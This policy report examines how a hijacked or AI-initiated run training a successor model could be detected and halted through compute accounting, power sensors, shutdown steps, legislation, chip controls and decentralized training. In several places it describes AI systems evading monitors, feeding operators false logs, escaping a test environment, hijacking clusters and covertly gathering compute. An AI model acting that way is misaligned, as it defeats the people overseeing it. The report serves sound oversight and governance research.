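Spinning cooling fans show that a data center is operating, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions, run hundreds of small experiments or train a successor. Epoch AI often can't even tell which company is using a site, because the terms on which AI companies rent data centers are often secret.

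This matters less for an outside run, because under a ban 40,000 undeclared chips would be suspicious whatever they were doing. It matters most for a hijacked run, because everyone already knows about the cluster. A 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need only 3% of Colossus 2, or about 27 MW at that site's efficiency. Epoch AI finds that AI data centers typically average 60% to 80% of their power capacity. For Colossus 2, that range spans almost 190 MW, so nobody outside knows its normal consumption well enough to notice an extra 27 MW. If the AI took the chips from other jobs, the site's total power use might not change.

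The owner can do better with *compute accounting*, a method described by Scher and Thiergart. A data center records what each chip does, inspectors check the records, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. A 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 18% of the chips that OpenAI had at the end of 2025, which is hard to overlook. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take less than 2%, so the records would have to account for at least 98% of the company's computing time. The AI must also be unable to change the records or log its own run under the name of a real project.

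Inspectors could check such a ledger by repeating some of the recorded jobs on computers that both sides trust. Scher and Thiergart call that requirement "a tall order" between rival countries. A company checking its own cluster doesn't have to convince a rival, but it needs computers that its AI can't reach.

Measurements taken outside the chip are harder for software to falsify. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, placed a coil around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training a model or running one (inference). A program learned the current patterns of permitted work, in this case idling and inference, and flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When training alternated with permitted inference,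 the program caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

During 8.8 hours of permitted work, the program raised one false alarm. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, though a single false alarm is too few to give a reliable rate. A large training run would set off thousands of sensors at once and keep doing so, which should make it stand out from scattered errors, but Kimpson didn't test that. The method also depends on a trustworthy recording of the permitted work. If the recording is corrupt, the program can miss training without giving any sign that something is wrong.

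Even perfect sensors would be enough on their own only in data centers where all training is forbidden, such as those that have promised to do only inference. Leading AI companies routinely do large training runs, and the current may look much the same whether a researcher or an AI started the job. To catch a hijacked run there, someone would have to check the sensor readings against the ledger to find out who approved it.

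The other tools are at different stages of development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 hardware mechanisms, found that cloud companies can already recognize AI training from data such as power use and network traffic. Programs did so with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody had systematically tested them against customers who try to hide their training. Counters built into the chips could measure training directly. The counters in today's H100s are for finding faults, and Ansari rates them as weak protection against an operator who wants to cheat. Tamper-resistant counters would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Jack Clark's forecast for a model that fully trains its successor is the end of 2028, before most chips could have these counters.

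Limits on data connections may be quicker to introduce. A group of chips needs little outside bandwidth to answer questions in text, but a lot to take part in a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting chips communicate freely within groups of perhaps 128 while restricting connections between groups. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, but it would also prevent legitimate training, so it suits an inference site better than a developer's main cluster.

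For now, the most dependable methods require people on site. Inspectors can count chips, install cameras and return without warning. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes tamper-evident cameras, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses, and checking building plans for hidden rooms. It also proposes using suppliers' records, because a data center needs many specialized parts besides chips.

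In August 2026, Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* described the engineers working on automatic verification as "a small group". That December, the blogger David (in Somerville), who is not an expert, surveyed the field in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* and judged that its tools weren't ready to deploy. Without them, an inspector who can't tell what a cluster is doing can be sure it isn't training only if it is switched off. David concludes that a treaty to pause training today "would probably mean shutting data centers down".

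## Shutting down a site and cutting off new chips

The company that runs a cluster can end a training job in seconds without harming anyone else's work. Outsiders need stronger measures only if the company refuses, can't be reached, or has lost control of its own systems. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University, arranges the possible responses to an out-of-control AI in six steps, the last of which is the least precise and the most costly.

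| Step | Action | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Detect and monitor | Developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2 | Disconnect it voluntarily and cancel its passwords and access keys | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has accounts that no human knows about |
| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | Copies already run on hardware the developer doesn't control |
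| 4 | Shut down the data center | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, owners of shared data centers | Many private companies have to act, one missed connection is enough to fail, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

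The first two steps already look unreliable. Colgan and colleagues cite signs from testing that AI agents may be able to evade monitoring, and that agents have obtained and used accounts their operators didn't know about.

Cutting the power makes sense only after the earlier steps have failed. They could fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the AI has turned the developer's monitoring against the developer, or because people don't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI could cause all of these failures at once, for example by sending false readings to the people who would otherwise order a shutdown.

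Colgan and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that a mid-sized firm has fine-tuned for cyber operations and runs in rented data center space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, while giving the firm false logs that show nothing unusual. The developer of the original model has no control over the altered version or its hardware. Colgan and colleagues chose a moderately dangerous system because officials might disregard the legal obstacles in a national catastrophe.

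In the moderate case, the law still binds federal and state officials, and the white paper concludes that they could not lawfully cut the power fast enough. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026) explains that grid rules don't provide for disconnecting an industrial site urgently, especially not because its computers are harming people thousands of miles away. A court might eventually order the disconnection, but by then the AI could have copied itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues still consider the courts the realistic route when a company won't act, and they consider disconnection from the grid a weak backstop.

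The federal government has a power that looks similar, but it takes data centers off the grid on the understanding that their backup generators will keep the computers running. During hot weather in 2026, the Energy Department allowed grid operators to require data centers to switch to those generators to prevent blackouts. Spotlight PA (2026) reported in July that the department had issued six such authorizations since May for PJM, which manages the grid in much of the eastern United States.

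### How long backup power lasts

Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which data centers lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. PJM has recorded three large switches to backup power in Virginia since 2024. About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid in July 2024 and again in February 2025. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, found that the customers themselves had initiated the 2024 disconnection.

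The third event, on July 22, 2026, was the largest PJM has ever experienced. A high-voltage line failed at 7:56 a.m., and data centers that detected the disturbance switched almost 3,000 MW to their own generators. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage, which caused more data centers to leave the grid. Within two minutes, a total of about 3,800 MW had disconnected. The customers were back on the grid within half an hour, according to preliminary findings in *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026).

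Backup power can evidently carry many data centers through a half-hour interruption, but that doesn't show how long it would last against a deliberate cut-off. A site that draws 540 MW would burn about 85 truckloads of diesel a day. Police could stop the deliveries, and the site's tanks would probably run dry within a few days. The largest AI sites also increasingly install too few generators to run at full power, so some would have to shut down part of their computing immediately.

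The July event also suggests that disconnecting one training site wouldn't endanger a grid as large as PJM's. The grid lost seven times the power that a 90-day run of GPT-6 Astra's size would draw, and PJM restored the balance in nine minutes without significant harm to reliability. A smaller grid might have more trouble.

Some future sites will barely use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reported on 12 projects, with a total announced capacity of 10.6 GW, that plan to generate most of their own power. A utility couldn't switch these off, but most such plants need a steady supply of gas, so closing a pipeline valve could stop a finished site once its reserves ran out. New Mexico's top land official rejected a pipeline for one of the projects, Oracle's 2.5 GW Project Jupiter, and that decision could delay the project for years.

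It should at least get easier to find out whom to contact about a large data center. Draft NERC rules that Wharton describes would require the owners and operators of data centers of 50 MW or more to register if they connect to high-voltage lines. A site using 67 MW for a two-year run of 10²⁷ FLOP would meet the size threshold, but Parshall's more efficient version, at 32 MW, would not. The rules are meant to keep the grid stable, and registration wouldn't give anyone the power to shut a site down.

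### Why a training run is easier to halt

The white paper deals with models in use. In a training run, all the chips have to work together. If a tenth of them lose power, the rest soon stop too, because they can't complete the next step. Switching off one hall of a large building can therefore halt the whole run.

The halt may not last long. Chips often fail in large clusters, so training software can usually reload the latest checkpoint and continue with the remaining chips. A partial shutdown therefore mainly delays the run. If a run loses half its chips with 45 days to go, it will need about 90 more days to finish.

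Even a full shutdown leaves the checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the other numbers needed to resume training. Those other numbers can make it several times the size of the finished model, but for a model with a terabyte of weights, it would still fit on a few hard drives. Unlike a finished model, a checkpoint from early in a run isn't much use without another large cluster.

The required size of that cluster depends on how much of the run is left. If authorities halt a run of 10²⁷ FLOP halfway, finishing it in another 90 days would take 160,000 H100s. After a halt at 90%, it would take 32,000, and at 99%, only 3,200, which a customer could rent. A late halt therefore has to cover many more sites than an early one.

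*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containing an AI from removing the threat it poses, and warns that lifting containment too early means starting over. For a training run, removing the threat would mean destroying every checkpoint. Since nobody can prove that the last copy is gone, the restrictions would have to stay in place.

Court delays matter less for stopping a training run than for stopping a model already in use. A court order that takes two weeks is useless against an AI that can copy itself in hours, but it would arrive in time to stop most of a 90-day training run. Colossus 2 could finish the same run in 26 days, so more than half the work would be done by the time the order arrived.

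Cutting the site's network connection would prevent a model in use from doing much to the outside world, but a training run could continue offline if its data were already in the building. Cutting the connection would still be worthwhile, because it would make it much harder for an AI to send the checkpoint somewhere else.

The owner's difficulty in a hijacked run is reacting fast enough. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that OpenAI is working toward "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with one AI watching what others write as they reason. Such a system could react faster than a person, but it relies on the first of the six steps, and an AI that hid its activity from the monitor wouldn't trigger the shutdown.

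### What the law allows in December 2026

If the owner started the run on purpose, stopping it may depend on whether a government could order a halt. The closest proposal in the U.S. Congress to a general shutdown power is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced in the House on July 23. It would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to do so after certain incidents.

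The incidents include an AI sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitors, getting unauthorized access to its own weights, or pursuing a goal that its developer and operator didn't intend. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage also counts. A company could appeal but would have to obey in the meantime.

The bill is much better suited to stopping a model in use than a training run. It lists stopping inference and cutting off users among the actions the department could order, but doesn't mention stopping a training run. It applies to a company only if that company offers the model to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, so it would not normally cover a successor still in training. The department could perhaps shut down an older, commercial model that was managing the run, but the training software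 might keep running without it.

The bill's deadlines and fines would also be weak against a fast training run. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, more than half the time Colossus 2 would need for a run of Astra's size. A company that defied an order could be fined $20 million a day, or $1.8 billion over 90 days, which is about the cost of renting the chips for such a run at the top of the price range. A company that expected the successor AI to be worth far more might pay the fines, although the government could also take it to court.

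A company that received an order under the bill would have to preserve the model's weights. Investigators would need the weights to understand what went wrong, but someone would have to guard the file that the shutdown was meant to keep out of use.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A pre-release model called GPT-5.6 Sol had escaped its test environment, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). The disclosure gave the bill its publicity, but the draft text is dated July 13, before the public knew of the breach. That timing may explain why the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, even though the breach began in a test of an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*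 (2026) notes.

TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that a shutdown order could interrupt the work of businesses that depend on these models. The bill would partly address this by having the department weigh the risk to critical infrastructure and consider slowing a model down, restricting some of its abilities, or moving users to an earlier version before shutting it off.

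The Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argued that such a switch would cause the disaster it is supposed to prevent. Hackers could target a shutdown mechanism, but the risk is greatest for remote commands that can turn off a model everywhere, and much lower for a breaker that someone has to operate by hand at one site.

At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in early January. If it isn't, he or someone else will have to introduce it again. Lieu will chair the House Democratic caucus in the next Congress, which should help.

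Three other proposals would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the publication Transformer. None was law as of December 4:

- The FRONTIER Act, from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is before the House. Trahan published an outline of a revised version on November 19, but Broadband Breakfast reported at the end of the month that the text of the revision had not followed.
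- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

Requiring approval before release comes too late to stop training, and a company could use an unreleased successor for its own research. The SAFE AI Act looks more useful, because evaluators inside a company might learn of an authorized training run while it was still under way. According to *The midterms weren't really about data centers* (Krueger, 2026), Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also proposed a ban on superintelligence in September, which many people dismissed as a messaging exercise.

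So as of December 2026, no American official has a clear legal power to quickly stop a company from training a successor on its own hardware. Colgan and colleagues add that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. The Kill Switch Act is a partial exception, since it would make companies build and maintain the means of shutdown. But it would give the department no power over a utility if a company refused to shut a system down.

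### What happens if chip deliveries stop

A government could also try to keep new chips from reaching AI developers. The effect would depend on where in the supply chain it acted. If ASML stopped selling its machines, TSMC could keep making chips with the ones it has for as long as it could maintain them. If TSMC stopped making AI chips, deliveries would end within months, once the chips already in production had shipped. Stopping the supply of high-bandwidth memory would have a similar effect. Every leading AI chip needs this memory to supply data to the processor fast enough, and nearly all of it comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

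*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) discusses a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips. Only a few dozen factories can make the most advanced chips, and these factories are large, expensive and fragile. Rival countries could check from satellite images and electricity use that a factory was idle, so nobody would have to work out what a data center's chips were doing. Barnett and colleagues, who work at MIRI and favor a halt, judge that this check faces no technical hurdles.

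They suggest that a moratorium might delay dangerous AI by decades, even without control over existing chips. This assumes that the hardware needed for dangerous AI may not have been built yet. They wrote in July 2025 and expected the supply of AI computing to grow tenfold in two years. Much of that growth has since happened.

If training a successor takes about 10²⁷ FLOP, enough chips already exist to do it. A 90-day run of that size needs only 1.6% of the H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025.

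A halt in chip deliveries would start to matter as training runs got larger. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run in late 2027 would need 1.6 million H100s for 90 days. That is slightly less than OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025, though those chips are spread over several sites and busy with other work. The largest run in late 2028 would need eight million, or 40% of all the computing capacity sold by the end of 2025, and no single company has close to that many. A halt today would therefore have little effect on the next generation of models but probably a large effect on the one after it. Chips also break, so without replacements the stock would slowly shrink.

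### Smuggled chips and Chinese chips

Halting chip sales to some buyers but not others creates a reason to smuggle. AI chips are small and valuable, and smugglers have already taken some to China despite American export controls. A training run of Astra's size could be done in two years with 40,000 H100s, which fit into 5,000 ordinary eight-chip servers.

Sellers can record where they ship chips, and inspectors can visit to check that the chips are still there. Barnett and colleagues rate both methods as technically ready. A more ambitious idea is for each chip to report its own location. A trusted computer sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the computer times the exchange. Light takes about a millisecond to travel 200 km through optical fiber. If the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than about 1,000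 km away along the cable.

That could show a chip had left for another continent, but not which building it was in. It also depends on a key that nobody can extract from the chip. A chip that never responds might be smuggled, broken or in storage, so someone still has to go and look. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues gave hardware location tracking their lowest readiness rating, which they use for technology without a working prototype. Location tracking would also be hard to add to the millions of chips already sold.

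Location checks on American chips would not locate Huawei's, and a halt by foreign suppliers would not stop the Huawei chips already installed. Huawei's site at Horinger could complete a run of Astra's size in about a year. Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, so losing foreign supplies would still hurt China. But if Chinese factories kept producing while everyone else stopped, China's share of the world's computing would grow. Other governments probably would not accept that for long unless an agreement also covered China.

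### Chips or data centers

In the November 2026 elections, voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centers. Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues that stopping new data centers isn't enough and that governments should target the chips. There is good reason to agree, since a company that can't build new sites can still put newer, more efficient chips into its old ones. A ban on construction alone would let the capacity of existing sites keep rising.

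Krueger and 26 other researchers propose a "hardwired" pause, in which factories would stop making chips that can train models and make "inference-only" chips instead. These chips could run only approved models, even if stolen or smuggled abroad. Customers could keep using AI, so this would be much less disruptive than ending chip production. Barnett and colleagues rated inference-only hardware as needing significant effort before it could be used in practice, so this wouldn't be a quick measure.

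The plan also has to deal with the chips that already exist. Krueger says governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of them. If so, the remaining 0.1% would be about 20,000 H100-equivalents, based on sales through 2025. Together they would take four years to complete a run of Astra's size, but less than five months to complete one of 10²⁶ FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten's work on sales records suggested that about a million might remain unaccounted for, fifty times as many. The case for a hardwired pause depends heavily on which figure is more accurate and on how many of the missing chips could end up in the same cluster.

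The measures also differ in how fast they work and whom else they affect:

| Measure | Time needed to stop a run | What it reaches | Cost to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner ends the job | Seconds | One run | Almost none |
| Operator shuts down the site | Minutes or hours, plus any wait for a court | Everything at the site | All its customers lose service |
| Utility cuts the grid connection | Moments without backup power, perhaps days with it | A site that relies on the grid | All the site's customers, and possibly its neighbors |
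| Suppliers halt chip deliveries | No effect on a run that already has its chips | Future clusters, except those with Chinese or smuggled chips | Everyone who wants to buy AI chips |
| Factories switch to inference-only chips | No effect on a run that already has its chips | Future clusters, with the same exceptions | Anyone who wants to train a model |

Only the first three can stop a run in progress. Chip controls can make the next run smaller or later, and they make a shutdown harder to undo by leaving fewer places where someone could resume the run from a checkpoint.

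The harm a shutdown would do to others could easily determine whether officials act in time. A hijacked run of 10²⁶ FLOP might occupy 3% of Colossus 2 for 90 days. If nobody could tell which 3%, stopping it would mean switching off more than thirty uninvolved chips for every one in the run, along with any hospital or business service that used them. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be more willing to order drastic measures if they know the harm will be manageable. For a data center, that means arranging in advance for essential services to move to another site.

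## Training spread over many small sites

Satellite searches and power cuts work best against a training run that occupies a large building. Training has usually needed such a building because the chips exchange so much data. Since 2023, researchers have developed methods that require far less data exchange, and several groups have trained models on chips in different cities connected only by the internet. If such runs could reach 10²⁷ FLOP, an outside run might never need a site that a satellite could recognize.

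### Why distance slows training

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe the fast links that let chips pool their adjustments after every step. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes per second, and servers exchange tens of gigabytes per second with one another. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, more than a thousand times slower than the links between servers. One exchange takes roughly

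*t* = 2 × *N* × *b* / *v*,

where *N* is the number of weights, *b* is the number of bits used for each adjustment, and *v* is the connection speed in bits per second. The 2 is there because each site has to send and receive. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. Over home connections, each exchange would take about eight days. The training involved some 235,000 of them, so the run would last 5,000 years.

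In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that exchanges data much less often. Every site starts with the same weights, *θ*, and trains alone on its own share of the data for many steps. Site *r* ends up with slightly different weights, *θ_r*. The sites then average their changes and update the shared model:

new *θ* = *θ* − *α* × average of (*θ* − *θ_r*).

If *α* is 1, the new model is the average of all the sites' copies. Each site downloads it and starts another round. In tests of DiLoCo, sites could train alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, which cuts the traffic 500-fold.

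Sites can also compress what they send. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) had each site train alone for 30 steps and then send only its largest changes, in a form at least 146 times smaller than the full set. Communicating less often and compressing the changes together cut the traffic by a factor of more than 4,000. Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time.

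The method wastes some computing even when the chips are never idle, because copies of the model that train separately diverge. Experiments suggest that using eight sites instead of one has about the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a run on *n* sites needs 1.5^(log₈ *n*) times as much compute as a run at one site. For 10,000 sites, that is about 6 times as much. Epoch AI calls this a naive extrapolation, and 10,000 is more than a thousand times the number of sites in the experiments.

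DiLoCo also requires each site to hold the whole model, which rules out home computers for large models. Avraham and colleagues at the company Pluralis Research instead gave each computer a few of the model's layers and sent the intermediate results between computers over the internet, compressed about a hundredfold. This approach gets easier as models grow, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data to send but quadruples the computing to do between transfers.

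### One company with several large sites

A company can also spread a run over its own data centers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5 and Google did with Gemini 1.5. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls this distributed training and reserves "decentralised" for runs in which many separate parties contribute chips and nobody is in charge. The difference matters for stopping a run, because a distributed run has a single owner whom a government could order to stop.

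Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* analyzes a much larger case, in which a company links 23 American sites of 300 to 800 MW with 4,800 km of its own optical fiber. Together, the sites could do 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days, fifty times the computation used to train GPT-6 Astra. Spreading out the training would add at most five days, and the network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers.

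Even the smallest of these sites would draw more power than Huawei's site at Horinger, which researchers measured from satellite images. Building the fiber links would also take permits and digging across several states. The sites would exchange data about every five seconds, so shutting down one would halt the others until engineers rearranged the run. Such a run would be bigger and more complicated than one in a single building, but not much harder to find or stop.

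### Thousands of small sites

Runs over the ordinary internet have been far smaller. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest had used about 1,000 times less compute than leading models such as Grok 4. They were growing about 20-fold a year, though, while the largest runs overall grew fivefold. If both trends held, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. (A gap of exactly 1,000 would close in five, so the estimate implies a gap of about 2,000.)

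Several groups published new runs in 2026. The compute figures below are six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, and the last column compares them with Astra's 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Run | Year | Weights | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Astra's run was larger by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 17,000× |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 3,500× |
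| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 2,100× |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3 × 10²² | 39,000× |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 million× |

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest of these runs with published results. An average of about 17 participants contributed to each round, and each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, so ordinary home computers could not take part. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 70B from 2023. *ImportAI 449* (2026), an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, describes it as a model that people would have been pleased to use in 2023 or 2024 but that seems a bit old-fashioned in 2026. Covenant-72B is still a big improvement on Consilience, which used more than half as much training compute but did no better than random guessing on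 MMLU.

Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B, but its training run was tiny. Its developers trained it for about two days on 48 chips in five American data centers, then stopped because of the cost, according to Cruz's *Orion-100B*. In April 2026, the network that had hosted Covenant-72B planned a run with a trillion weights, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). Announcements of a model's size can be misleading, because the number of weights alone doesn't determine how much compute a run uses.

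The published runs of 2026 did not close the gap. Covenant-72B used less than twice as much compute as Consilience, far short of the 20-fold increase implied by the earlier trend, and Astra then moved the frontier further ahead. At the growth rates from December 2025, closing the gap between Covenant-72B and Astra would again take about five and a half years. One slow year doesn't disprove a trend that goes back to 2020, but that trend started from very small runs, which are much easier to scale 20-fold because doing so takes only a few dozen more chips.

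Whether a successor can be stopped is better judged by comparing internet runs with the compute that successor needs than with the frontier. A successor that needs 10²⁷ FLOP will still need about that much when companies are training with 10²⁹, unless methods improve. If growth of 20-fold a year resumed, internet runs would go from Covenant-72B's size to Astra's in about two and a half years, or a little over three allowing for a sixfold loss of efficiency.

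A shortage of chips may stop this growth first. Epoch AI looked at two older networks to see how much hardware people have been willing to pool. One was Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins for medical research. It reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to GPT-4's training run and a fiftieth of Astra's. According to Kryś and colleagues, the volunteers contributed some 280,000 graphics chips and 4.8 million ordinary processors. About 2,400 H100s would match the network's peak speed. Kryś and colleagues caution that simulating proteins and training AI are very different jobs, so even this comparison may overstate how useful the network would be for training.

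Bitcoin's network is much larger than the networks that train AI over the internet. Epoch AI values its equipment at $30 billion, enough to pay for a one-gigawatt AI data center that could do a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's machines can't train AI models, but their value shows how much people will invest in equipment when a network pays them. Epoch AI concludes that training runs over the internet could use 50 to 5,000 times more compute than they did in 2025 but are unlikely to catch up with frontier runs this decade.

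Researchers disagree about whether slow connections would prevent such growth. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researcher Ege Erdil says training a leading model on a network of ordinary computers is almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. In a later review, Epoch AI is more optimistic about the technology and mainly doubts that anyone will gather enough chips. Covenant-72B supports this optimism about the technology, at least for a couple of dozen well-equipped sites.

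Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pretraining because most of the work is generating answers, which each site can do alone. The company Prime Intellect used more than 800 computers in this way to train INTELLECT-2. However, Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which the model seemed to do worse than the one it started from, for reasons that remain unclear.

### Whether such a run has an off-switch

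Kryś and colleagues warn that a decentralized run might leave nobody to hold accountable and no obvious place to intervene. In the network they describe, computers coordinate directly with one another, new ones can join without anyone's approval, and training continues when some fail. They acknowledge that nobody had built a fully decentralized training system when they wrote in 2025.

The main runs of 2026 weren't fully decentralized either. Avraham and colleagues say that their run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes". A Pluralis server controlled who could join, and only the company's own computers did the averaging. In the Covenant-72B run, a program called a validator selected which contributions to use in each round, and participants exchanged their contributions through online storage from one company, Cloudflare. A court order to Pluralis or Cloudflare could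 have interrupted these runs.

Keeping such a run halted could be harder. In April 2026, the founder of Covenant AI left the network behind Covenant-72B, alleging that one of the network's co-founders held central control. Participants then restarted Covenant's three projects from open-source code without a central operator, according to BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to blockchain developers. Restarting a project is different from finishing an interrupted run. But each of Covenant-72B's participants had needed a full copy of the model, and Lidin and colleagues also published checkpoints, so seizing the computers at most of the sites would not have removed the model.

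A partial shutdown also does less damage to training spread over many sites than to training in one data center. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's engineers recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, any of which could hold up the whole cluster. In the Pluralis run, computers joined 669 times and left 607 times over 40 days without slowing the training much. If authorities shut down a tenth of the sites in a run like this, the rest would continue training.

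But authorities wouldn't have to find every site. Suppose a run on 10,000 equal sites has two years left and authorities shut down 9,000 of them. Under the same rule for lost efficiency, the remaining 1,000 would need about 13 years to finish. For most purposes, that delay would be equivalent to stopping the run, provided the operator can't replace the missing chips.

### How an AI would get the chips

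Kryś and colleagues stress that spreading out a training run doesn't reduce the computing it needs. With the sixfold loss, a two-year run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 240,000 H100s across 10,000 sites, instead of 40,000 in one cluster. Those 240,000 chips are more than 1% of all the AI computing capacity sold through 2025, and about a quarter of the million H100-equivalents that might remain untraced after a thorough check of sales records. Enough untraced chips could therefore exist, but they would belong to many different owners.

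Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, told the publication Transformer that only about a dozen companies own enough data center capacity to train a leading model, even if they combine several sites. Cloud companies also know which customers rent large amounts of capacity. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that developers could use distributed training to exceed proposed compute limits at extra cost, but that chip registries with memory limits would make such training much easier to detect.

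An AI without a company behind it would first need money. Cruz estimates that a machine with eight B200s rents for about $50 an hour. Matching 240,000 H100s would take 12,000 of these machines and cost $600,000 an hour, or more than $10 billion over two years.

Volunteers would be cheaper, but home computers are weak. The Pluralis run used 330 contributors' machines, most with consumer graphics chips, and did about as much useful computing as 20 H100s running at the speed Meta achieved. A run of Astra's size would need around 700,000 such machines for two years, even if adding machines didn't reduce efficiency. Nobody could recruit that many people secretly, and the AI would have to either lie to them about the purpose or find a great many who approved of it.

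An AI could avoid paying for computing time by stealing it, but any owner might notice and cut the AI off. The largest supply an AI could plausibly reach without permission is its own developer's cluster, and a training run hijacked there wouldn't need the internet. Otherwise, the AI would probably need help from a wealthy organization or a government. Investigators could then look for the people involved and trace their payments and contracts, even if they couldn't find the sites in aerial or satellite images.

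A smaller run would be much easier to arrange, but it wouldn't have to be decentralized. A single site with 400 H100s, few enough to rent, could do 10²⁵ FLOP in two years.

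## How better algorithms shrink the hardware needed

Better training methods reduce the total computing in a run, which spreading it over many sites does not. A run that needs its own data center today could later fit on hardware that a customer can rent. The rate of *algorithmic progress*, *a*, is the factor by which the training compute for a fixed capability falls in a year. If that capability takes *C*₀ FLOP now, then after *t* years it takes

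*C* = *C*₀ / *a*^*t*.

Despite the name, better training data counts too, because a model can learn as much from fewer tokens if the tokens are well chosen.

Barnett reports estimates of *a* ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. The table shows how much the hardware needed depends on *a*. It starts from a 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which takes 320,000 H100s and 540 MW with today's methods.

| Fall in compute | What the 90-day run would then need | At 3-fold a year | At 10-fold | At 60-fold |
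|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54-fold | 10 MW, about the smallest site that satellites reliably find | 3.6 years | 1.7 years | 1 year |
| 1,000-fold | 320 H100s, which a customer can rent | 6.3 years | 3 years | 1.7 years |
| 320,000-fold | One H100 | 11.5 years | 5.5 years | 3.1 years |

Barnett thinks controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip, which is weaker than an H100, could train a catastrophically dangerous model. The table assumes a constant rate of progress, and that assumption becomes less reliable with each row.

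### How researchers measure it

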